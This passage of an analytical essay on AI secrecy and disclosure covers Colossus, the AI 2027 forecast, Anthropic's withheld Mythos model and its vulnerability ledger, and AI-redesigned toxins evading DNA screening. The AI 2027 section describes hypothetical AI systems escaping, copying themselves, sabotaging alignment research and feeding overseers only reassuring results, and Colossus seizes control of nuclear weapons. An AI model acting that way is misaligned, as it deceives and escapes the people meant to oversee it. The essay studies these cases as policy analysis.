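It's harder to find anyone outside the two governments who gains from the missile stories in *Colossus*. The stories may prevent panic, or public demands for revenge that could start a war. They also spare the president from admitting that he has given away control of the country's nuclear weapons and cannot get it back. Colossus also gains time, because nobody outside a small circle can object while it extends its power. It later orders the two governments to aim their missiles at every country not yet under its control. Those countries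 most urgently need the truth, but the cover stories are meant for them too.

If the first premise is right, telling the truth would not have saved Guliyev or his wife. It might have prevented Aloy and everyone she knows from being born. The lie therefore arguably improved the outcome, provided civilians would have stopped fighting without it.

Telling the public the truth about the missiles probably wouldn't have defeated Colossus either, since nobody could reach the machine and it would have punished any open attack. But people living near missile bases could have moved away before Colossus detonated two of the warheads. Disclosure would have been most useful before anyone switched the machine on. In the novel, Forbin tells the president he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power. The president dismisses them, and the public learns about Colossus only once the decision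 is irreversible.

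## AI 2027: a laboratory and a government that keep the public months behind

The public in *Colossus* learns about the machine too late to object. *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes an American company that keeps its best AI systems from the public for most of a year with the White House's help. Meanwhile, Chinese spies inside the company report on the systems.

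### A forecast in the form of a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, worked out the events of AI 2027 with two other researchers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team extrapolated trends in computing power and AI performance, wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

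*AI 2027* is a forecast, so unlike fiction it can be judged by whether its predictions come true. Moore had to keep *Battlestar Galactica* tense, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they aim for predictive accuracy, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. In July 2025 they delayed their median estimate for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half. According to a note from that November, 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

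The claims about secrecy are harder to check. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and nearly all the concealment happens in 2027. There is also no trend from which to predict whom a company will tell. The scenario's treatment of secrecy rests mostly on informed guesses about how executives and officials behave.

AI 2027 could also change the events it predicts. Vice President JD Vance indicated in an interview that he had read it. Its writers insist that they weren't recommending anything, but some readers took it mainly as a warning about competition with China. That reading could lead officials to tighten secrecy as easily as to relax it.

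### Who learns what, and when

By January 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain has a system called Agent-2 that triples the speed of its research. The company's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the system. But it also wants to use Agent-2 for its own research, so an outsider couldn't tell which reason led to the decision.

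About 250 people are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do. Of the 200 at OpenBrain, 140 work on making its systems more capable and 10 on alignment, which means getting the systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The 50 outside the company are officials from the White House, the defence and energy departments, and two agencies that deal with AI safety and cybersecurity. None of them is a legislator or a judge. By Pozen's reasoning this is still quite a deep secret, because only the company's staff and the president's officials are supposed to know it.

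The spies make their own arrangements. In February they help China steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The gap between what China and the American public know then looks like this:

| System | OpenBrain has it | What China gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | The weights, in February | No release |
| Agent-3 | March | Its capabilities and design, by August | A smaller version, in July |
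| Agent-4 | September | The plans, by August | A leaked memo, in October |

The public is further behind than it appears from the dates alone. By September, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so in the month or so before the leak it makes roughly four years of progress at the old speed.

America's allies are only slightly better informed. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company defines deployment as release to outsiders, so it can use a model internally without showing it to the institute. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3, which is obsolete within weeks.

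OpenBrain also tightens its security by requiring clearances, though one spy passes the checks and stays. It fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers.

### The memo and the vote

In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their alignment work. They write an internal memo and ask the company to stop using the system until they understand it. The evidence is circumstantial, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. While executives hesitate, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*.

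This is the first the public has heard of Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House announces that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight. In practice, the oversight is a joint committee of company leaders and officials, which takes over the decision about Agent-4.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and by 2030 almost everyone is dead. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure.

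The same leak comes before both votes, so the scenario can't show that disclosure would save anyone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the disastrous ending first, as the most plausible continuation, and added the more hopeful one afterwards. They also had the researchers catch Agent-4, though they think it very plausible that nobody would have caught it, in which case there would have been no memo to leak.

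The slower ending gives a believable account of how openness might help. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five and makes it less likely that everyone shares the same mistake. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, get contradictory answers and collect enough evidence to shut it down. In the other ending, no outsider checks what the committee sees, and Agent-5 makes sure it sees only reassuring results, which leaves the committee about as badly informed as the public had been.

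Even in the better ending, the committee might have kept its advantages to itself. Before the 2028 election it has to decide who may use the best AI for campaign advice. It gives both main parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because someone might leak the secret if it didn't.

### Whether the rival finds out anyway

In the scenario, secrecy keeps information from the American public but not from China. Kokotajlo argued for openness directly in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the same month. He argues that secrecy makes it more likely that people will lose control of AGI, or that a few of them will use it to gain too much power. He used to worry that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to find out whether or not the American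 public is told. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

In his own scenario, however, secrecy against China partly works. Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that China keeps "near-parity", which slightly overstates its position. China gets the weights of one system out of three and, with less computing power, runs its research at half OpenBrain's speed. In August the White House wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last spy.

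Model weights are easier to protect than research ideas. Agent-3 takes up about ten terabytes, so OpenBrain can make it much harder to steal by closing some of its fastest internet connections. That doesn't protect research ideas, many of which are short enough for an employee to explain at a party. The writers also chose to have China steal a full set of weights only once. Someone who commented on the scenario before publication later guessed that China would probably have done so again.

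*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Acharya and Delaney, lists several real security failures. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither incident involved a foreign state stealing a leading model's weights. They make it plausible that China could learn a developer's secrets, but don't show that it would do so as reliably as Kokotajlo expects.

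His argument for disclosure doesn't depend on China knowing everything, though. OpenBrain could have told the public that Agent-2 existed and roughly what it could do without publishing the weights. If Chinese intelligence already had that information, the announcement would have done little harm.

Disclosure might have given away more to other American companies, as a reader of the essay pointed out, since they are unlikely to spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Companies that learned how far ahead OpenBrain was might have copied its approach. In the scenario, they ask for regulation when they realise they are losing, but by July OpenBrain has too much support from the president for them to succeed. If they had known in January, they might have asked in time.

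### Whether the public stays in the dark

OpenBrain conceals Agent-4 until the leak, and it withholds Agent-2 from the public altogether. Developers in 2025 and 2026 also kept strong systems to themselves, but in the best-known cases they announced them. Acharya and Delaney cite an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition. The public knew about the result in August 2025, even though OpenAI didn't plan to release the model for months. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic said that it had used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development. It also reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with the model, the kind of figure OpenBrain would have kept among its 250 insiders.

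Companies have commercial reasons for this openness. In a sceptical reply to *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader expects intense competition and thinks a sudden leap in AI would have enormous market value. Both make it harder to imagine one isolated group pulling far ahead unnoticed. But the incentive could reverse because, as the AI Frontiers article points out, a company whose AI speeds up research has good reason not to sell that help to its competitors.

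In 2025 outsiders often lacked evidence about safety, even for models they could use. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI published no safety document for GPT-4.1. So *AI 2027* matches events best where outsiders have to take a company's word that its systems are safe.

This comparison is biased because it can't include a system that no outsider has heard of. A few announced models therefore don't show that developers have no deep secrets.

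The scenario's secret is also unusually easy to keep, for two reasons. The truth sounds like science fiction, so many people who hear rumours of it aren't inclined to believe them. And Agent-4 never tries to leave its data centre, so only an insider can expose it. By contrast, the AI agents that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 left traces that their victims could find.

### Reporting on systems that stay inside

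OpenBrain's trick with the word "deployment" has a real counterpart. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, starts from the expectation that developers will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can use them. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that American and European rules mainly address systems offered to outside users. Some rules don't make clear whether they cover internal use. Others call for an assessment at a single point in time, though the developer may keep changing the system afterwards. Regulators also have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist.

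Charnock and colleagues try to close the definitional loophole by looking at what a system does. In their proposal, a model counts as internally deployed if it does work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. They recommend that developers begin with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours do you monitor, and what will you do if you see them?
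- How do your internal models' capabilities differ from those of your public ones?
- What safeguards do you apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to your training process does a human expert review, and how?

Honest answers would have told outsiders a good deal about OpenBrain. The answer to the second question would have revealed Agent-2's hacking ability in January. The fourth question would have been awkward to answer by April, when people need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work.

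Under the proposed timetable, the developer would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in how it uses its internal models. At OpenBrain's speed in September, 90 days would cover about thirteen years of progress, so timely reporting would depend on the developer recognising a significant change and admitting it. Charnock and colleagues discuss a suggestion to require an update whenever something invalidates the developer's published argument that its system is safe.

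They accept that outsiders may be unable to verify such a report, and that pressure to publish could discourage developers from looking too closely at their own practices. A report can also be inaccurate without being a deliberate lie. Because OpenBrain's systems have passed its tests, it assures the president that they are fully obedient. An outside examiner might have caught the error, and real developers have begun to allow similar examinations. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2026 METR examined the strongest internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in the first review of internal risks to cover several companies.

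Critics of these proposals worry about practical details. A reader commenting on the Transformer article asks how developers can share test results without leaking them to rivals or hostile states, and whether compulsory disclosure would lead developers to hide their models. Confidential reports to government are the usual compromise. Acharya and Delaney want the US government to require more information about internal systems. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

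In *AI 2027*, the government knows about Agent-2 almost from the start. Officials are most interested in using it for cyberwarfare, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The president adds some security requirements to OpenBrain's contract and lets the work continue. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who later became a White House AI adviser, called for transparency to a wider audience than the government. They argued, as quoted in Transformer, that deliberative regulation is impossible if the public, and even many experts, "have no idea what is being built".

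## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer withholds a model and the flaws it found

OpenBrain hides its best systems, but a developer can also announce a model and refuse to release it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in February 2019. It published only the smallest version and withheld the larger ones, along with the training data and code. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and others complained that they couldn't study the risks of a model they couldn't run. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two graduate students published their own replica of the largest version, built without OpenAI's help. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because nobody knows what an immediate release would have done, it's unclear whether the fear was exaggerated or the nine-month delay gave people time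 to prepare.

### Who got the model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a machine.

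*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's next-best model at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. The older model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. This ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not specific training, so other developers could expect their models to acquire it too.

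Anthropic withheld the model and the details of most of the flaws but disclosed that both existed, which made them shallow secrets in Pozen's terms. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, explained the choice in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. He said that the security industry needed to know what was coming and that other companies would probably match the model in six to 18 months. Axios also reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies.

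The announcement revealed to attackers that AI could find flaws in almost any widely used program, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. But reporters had already written about Mythos, so its existence was no longer much of a secret. Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned a general release of this version, so the company may have given up less by withholding it than it appeared to.

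Anthropic itself chose who got access to the model. Eleven outside partners joined its defensive programme, Project Glasswing, at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay.

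Choosing organisations like these makes sense because when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, whereas a hospital with the same model might find the flaw and be unable to repair it. But the choice left many people depending on Anthropic's judgement. All eleven named partners are American, and none runs hospitals or a power grid. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over rivals that Anthropic left out. Anthropic briefed the US Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but a company official wouldn't tell Axios whether it had briefed the Pentagon, which it had been feuding with for months.

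An invitation didn't guarantee access, either. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he recalls that the Linux Foundation's representatives offered him access to the model and he signed a contract, but weeks passed and he never got it. Eventually someone with access ran the model on curl and sent him a report.

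Anthropic said in April that it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 22 May it said that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. It promised a general release in the near future but gave no date. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) links to a report that 150 more organisations had gained access. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply to use a successor, Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions on cyber work. This widened access, but applicants still have to qualify, so it was not the promised general release.

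### How a private report becomes public

Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, and that describing them would be irresponsible. That figure covered potential flaws, most of which no human reviewer had yet confirmed. The rule Anthropic was following is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-standing practice in computer security. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy it works roughly like this:

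1. The model reports a possible flaw. A person reproduces it, checks that it is real and judges how serious it is. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to do most of this.
2. Anthropic or one of the firms privately sends the maintainer a report, with a suggested repair where possible.
3. The maintainer has 90 days. If nobody replies within 30, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
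4. The maintainer releases a repair and may publish an advisory. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, the standard identifier for publicly known vulnerabilities.
5. Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the repair.
6. If the 90 days run out without a repair, Anthropic publishes anyway, though it may give a maintainer who is making progress 14 more days.

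For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days.

The deadline prevents a maintainer from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. The wait after a repair is necessary because a repair protects only the people who install it. In May, for example, maintainers had already patched a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) noted that the technical details had not yet been published.

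This process relies on finders telling maintainers about flaws soon after discovering them. Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could check and report them. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had not yet reported 827 confirmed severe flaws to anyone who could repair them. The usual argument for secrecy doesn't cover those cases, because private reports are supposed to reach the maintainers.

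Reporting all the flaws at once might not have helped, though. Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers. Several told Anthropic they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

### Publishing a code instead of the flaw

In April Anthropic asked people to believe that thousands of flaws existed that it wouldn't describe. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify and offered hash commitments as a partial remedy.

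A hash function is a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its code, or to find two documents with the same code. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws uses a standard hash function called SHA-3-512.

To be able to prove later that it knew about a flaw, Anthropic writes a file containing the program's name, a description of the flaw, the steps for reproducing it and the severity ratings. It runs the file through SHA-3-512 to calculate a code and publishes only the code. Months later it publishes the file, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the results. If the codes match, Anthropic had that exact file when it published the code, so it can't have learned about the flaw from someone else's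 later announcement.

Until then, nobody can learn anything about the flaw from the code, not even which program has it. An attacker could in theory guess a file's entire contents and check the guess against the code, but the files contain far too much detail for that to work.

A matching code doesn't show that the file is true, because a file about an imaginary flaw would produce a valid code too. The severity rating is part of the file, so a code published in May can later prove that Claude had rated a flaw "high" by then, but not that the flaw deserved the rating. Anthropic (2026) warns that the "date committed" beside each code comes from its own records. That date can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated the code or first listed it, so the firm evidence is the date the code appeared in public.

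A company could also commit to a thousand guesses and later reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. The ledger, which Anthropic opened on 22 May, makes this harder to hide. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a code from the ledger, and it marks any entry it withdraws, so outsiders can count the withdrawals. An entry shows only the code and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer. Anthropic then adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery, and when the disclosure window closes, it names the program and the type of flaw. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, outsiders can't learn what it was.

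### Counting flaws and repairs

Anthropic's largest figure is the number of candidates, meaning all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws its models have reported, before anyone checks them. The figures below are for open-source software.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
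| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 217 |

The first four rows are Anthropic's own numbers. Coopersmith (2026) shared several of the May figures with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The ledger counts come from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck.

According to these figures, maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and about 12% by November. The 629 patches amount to less than 2% of all 37,966 candidates, but most of the candidates had never reached a maintainer.

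By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, as real. The confirmed flaws include some that somebody had already reported and others that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside what the program is meant to guard against. The percentage may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. Outside firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the flaws reported to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 to maintainers directly and says some may be false positives.

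The gap between the 629 patches Anthropic counts and the 217 fixed flaws in its ledger is probably less alarming than it looks. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic counted 421 patches and the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws. He wondered whether Anthropic was using AI to compile the ledger and reviewing it too little. More likely, Anthropic counts a patch as soon as the maintainer releases it but marks the entry as fixed only after the disclosure window closes. That would fit the ledger's rules, though neither Garrity nor Anthropic has confirmed it. If so, 629 repairs have been made, but outsiders can look up only 217 of them.

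Garrity also keeps his own count, which VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts at 442. It covers CVE numbers that he could trace to Anthropic through public records, including some missing from the ledger. Anthropic's count of 733 includes two kinds of identifiers, and a single flaw can have one of each, sometimes before anyone has patched it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a much larger figure, 18,000, for security issues that Anthropic fixed in its own internal systems.

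Anthropic's open-source totals also leave out the flaws that the Glasswing partners found in their own software. In May Anthropic said the partners had found more than ten thousand severe ones. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. The partners' work may therefore account for most of the benefit, but outsiders are even less able to check it.

Garrity says the November figures look like "a staggering failure". VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells vulnerability data and his September post ends by inviting readers to register for a demonstration. But most of his numbers come from Anthropic's own pages, where anyone can check them. He does make some mistakes, such as giving the number of duplicates in the ledger as 1,654 in one place and 1,670 in another.

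His argument about attacks is weaker. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. But private reporting is meant to get flaws repaired before attackers can use them, so attacks would also be very rare if it had worked perfectly.

### Whether outsiders could check the claims

Garrity makes a more basic complaint in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of severe flaws but offered very little evidence. Garrity points out that the company's April research gave a CVE number for only one flaw found by Mythos. Publishing the evidence would have helped attackers, but a company that was exaggerating could have given the same reason for withholding it. Outsiders therefore needed some way to test the claims without seeing the hidden flaws.

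Maintainers could provide part of the answer because they see the reports on their own software in full. The Mythos report on curl, which Stenberg received on 6 May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, his security team agreed with one and rated it low severity. Three were false positives and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better. He concluded that the hype had been mainly marketing, though he also thinks that AI tools in general find flaws far better than older software does.

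Stenberg himself says that curl is only one program. Developers have also searched it for flaws more thoroughly than almost any other program, so it's a poor guide to what Mythos might find in software that few people have examined.

Later results from curl are mixed. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos report found 18 flaws of low or medium severity. One was 25 years old, so the first Mythos scan had missed it. But on 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using a new service called OSS Scanner reported one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. Stenberg describes it in the series of posts that includes *Scrutinize our assessments*. He thinks a successful attack would have been very difficult, but his team still rated the flaw high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

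OSS Scanner also sends findings that no human has reviewed to maintainers who sign up for them. On 5 November, curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last was completely wrong, since Anthropic's suggested repair would have created the flaw it warned about. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which somewhat lowered the number classed as real. Stenberg doesn't know which model the service uses. The results are therefore better evidence for the value of human review than against Mythos Preview.

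Maintainers of other projects also tend to rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. In September Garrity looked at the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. By November the outside firms had given the same rating as Claude to 88% of 1,868 flaws, but Anthropic pays those firms, which is a reason for caution. Anthropic's explanation for the maintainers' lower ratings is that they often have special rules for their own projects that Claude doesn't know about.

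The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step task that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts but failed to complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that in May a newer version of the model completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

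Nobody was defending the simulated networks in the April tests, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would get into a well-defended one. AISI's results support Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model, that it could carry out attacks other models couldn't. They provide little evidence about how many of the thousands of flaws were serious.

Anthropic had not responded to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault reported Garrity's criticism on 11 November, but its May update addresses part of it. At the time of that update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic explained that most of the 90-day windows were still open and that some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. It also admitted that its reports were adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers. By November the windows for the flaws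 reported in May had closed, but Anthropic had sent more than two-thirds of its reports since May.

### Shorter deadlines

On 16 November Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers less time. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others, starting with flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also aim to call in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, and will wait 30 days instead of 45 after a patch before publishing full details.

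Anthropic reasons that the 90-day window suited a time when people wrote fixes at human speed and were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Models can now help write fixes, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If an attacker will probably find the flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for three months does little for users and leaves them unaware they need to protect themselves.

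Maintainers may not be able to keep up. In May Anthropic said that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, well within 30 days. But that average presumably leaves out the flaws that maintainers had not yet patched, which were most of them. If the backlog continues, Anthropic will either publish more unpatched flaws or grant many exceptions. The new policy allows exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 14-day extension and allows longer for unusually complex repairs. Anthropic also says it will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

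Anthropic hasn't kept strictly to the old deadline either. In June Garrity counted ten flaws that Anthropic hadn't revealed even though they had passed the 90-day limit. In November the company acknowledged that it had not published some severe flaws after the deadline, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The delay may well have protected users, but maintainers who expect Anthropic to extend a deadline have less reason to hurry.

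The maintainers of curl have instead asked people, since 26 October, to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and they now keep only high and critical ones private. Stenberg admits this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a weakness. But the small team was close to exhaustion, and when a report is public, anyone can help assess it and check the fix. Over the past few years, more than 90% of the reports to curl had quickly turned out to be below high severity, so most of the work of keeping reports secret had gone into flaws that posed little danger.

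## Protein design tools: a gap in DNA screening kept quiet until it was repaired

In October 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found a gap in the software that is meant to stop people from buying the DNA for a dangerous toxin. They treated it much as a security team treats a software flaw, telling the people who could repair it long before they told the public. But scientists expect to be able to check one another's results, so Horvitz and Wittmann also had to persuade a journal to publish a paper without some of its data.

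### How a DNA company checks an order

A biologist who wants to study a protein often starts by ordering the DNA that encodes it. As Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains, she sends the sequence to one of many companies that make DNA to order and receives a vial of the DNA within days.

Before making the DNA, a careful company checks who the customer is and what the ordered sequence would produce. Its software compares the sequence with known toxins and pathogens and flags anything similar. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) traces these checks to an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, in 2009 and to the US health department in 2010. The consortium now has more than 40 members in ten countries.

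Screening is voluntary, however. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) adds that some firms sell benchtop machines that let laboratories bypass the DNA companies.

Software that looks for resemblance also has a weakness, because AI tools can design proteins that have never existed in nature, and some of those might be dangerous without closely resembling any known toxin.

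### Who knew about the gap, and when

While preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Horvitz asked Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign the poison ricin so that screening software would miss it. They generated thousands of versions on a computer and asked two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), to screen them. Almost all went undetected. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, says that four companies took part in this first test, not two.

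The researchers' first report, listed under *The Paraphrase Project* on Eric Horvitz's website, is dated 27 October 2023. They shared it with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. According to The Tech, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council brought a copy of the paper to the workshop and advised against distributing it.

Jacob Beal, whose employer RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, asked the team whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. Telling such a person added little risk because she could find out most of it alone. But the rule could have excluded a small DNA company that needed the warning but couldn't repeat the experiment.

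| When | Who learned of the gap |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Twist, IDT, a small group at the workshop and a few officials |
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | The developers repairing the screening software |
| About July 2024 | DNA companies worldwide, through the industry consortium |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint that left out many details |
| October 2025 | The public, through a fuller paper in *Science* |

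Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft podcast that all the major screening platforms had a repair within a week or two. That first repair was for ricin. The team then spent months testing whether it would work for other proteins before telling the rest of the industry about the problem and where to get the updated software. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium and runs biosecurity at Twist, said the members were grateful. A warning is easier to welcome when it comes with a fix, but Diggans was on the research team himself, so he isn't the most independent witness.

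Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the work as a two-year confidential project. The gap itself was secret for about fourteen months, until the preprint came out. After that it was a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, because anyone could read that the gap had existed but could not see all the evidence. People who find software flaws usually set a deadline for publishing them, but Microsoft says this team waited until the industry had widely adopted the protective measures.

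### What the repair caught

To test the repairs, the team chose 62 toxins and ten viral proteins and used AI to generate 76,080 redesigned versions, which they gave to four developers of screening software. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

The screening tools' performance varied widely before the repair. *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool caught about 23% of the redesigned versions, and that detection of ricin variants sometimes fell to zero. After most of the developers had updated their tools, average detection reached 72%. Because the 23% comes from a single tool, comparing it with the 72% doesn't show the average improvement.

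An average of 72% leaves more than a quarter of the sequences unflagged, yet Science News and AIChE both report that only about 3% still get through. The figures probably describe different groups. The researchers used software to predict which redesigned proteins would fold into nearly the same shape as the original and might therefore still be harmful. The repaired tools caught almost all of those, and the 3% seems to be the share they missed. The 3% figure is more useful because missing a sequence that produces a harmless protein does no damage.

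The team relied on computer predictions, though, and never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be toxic. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall says that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. Natalio Krasnogor, a synthetic biologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, takes the risk seriously but points out that getting from a sequence to a useful amount of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. The gap may therefore have been less dangerous than the detection rates suggest.

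### A paper without all its data

The first repair took a week or two, but Wittmann says the team then spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some told them that nobody could build defences without this kind of information, while others thought the possible consequences so catastrophic that researchers should never share it.

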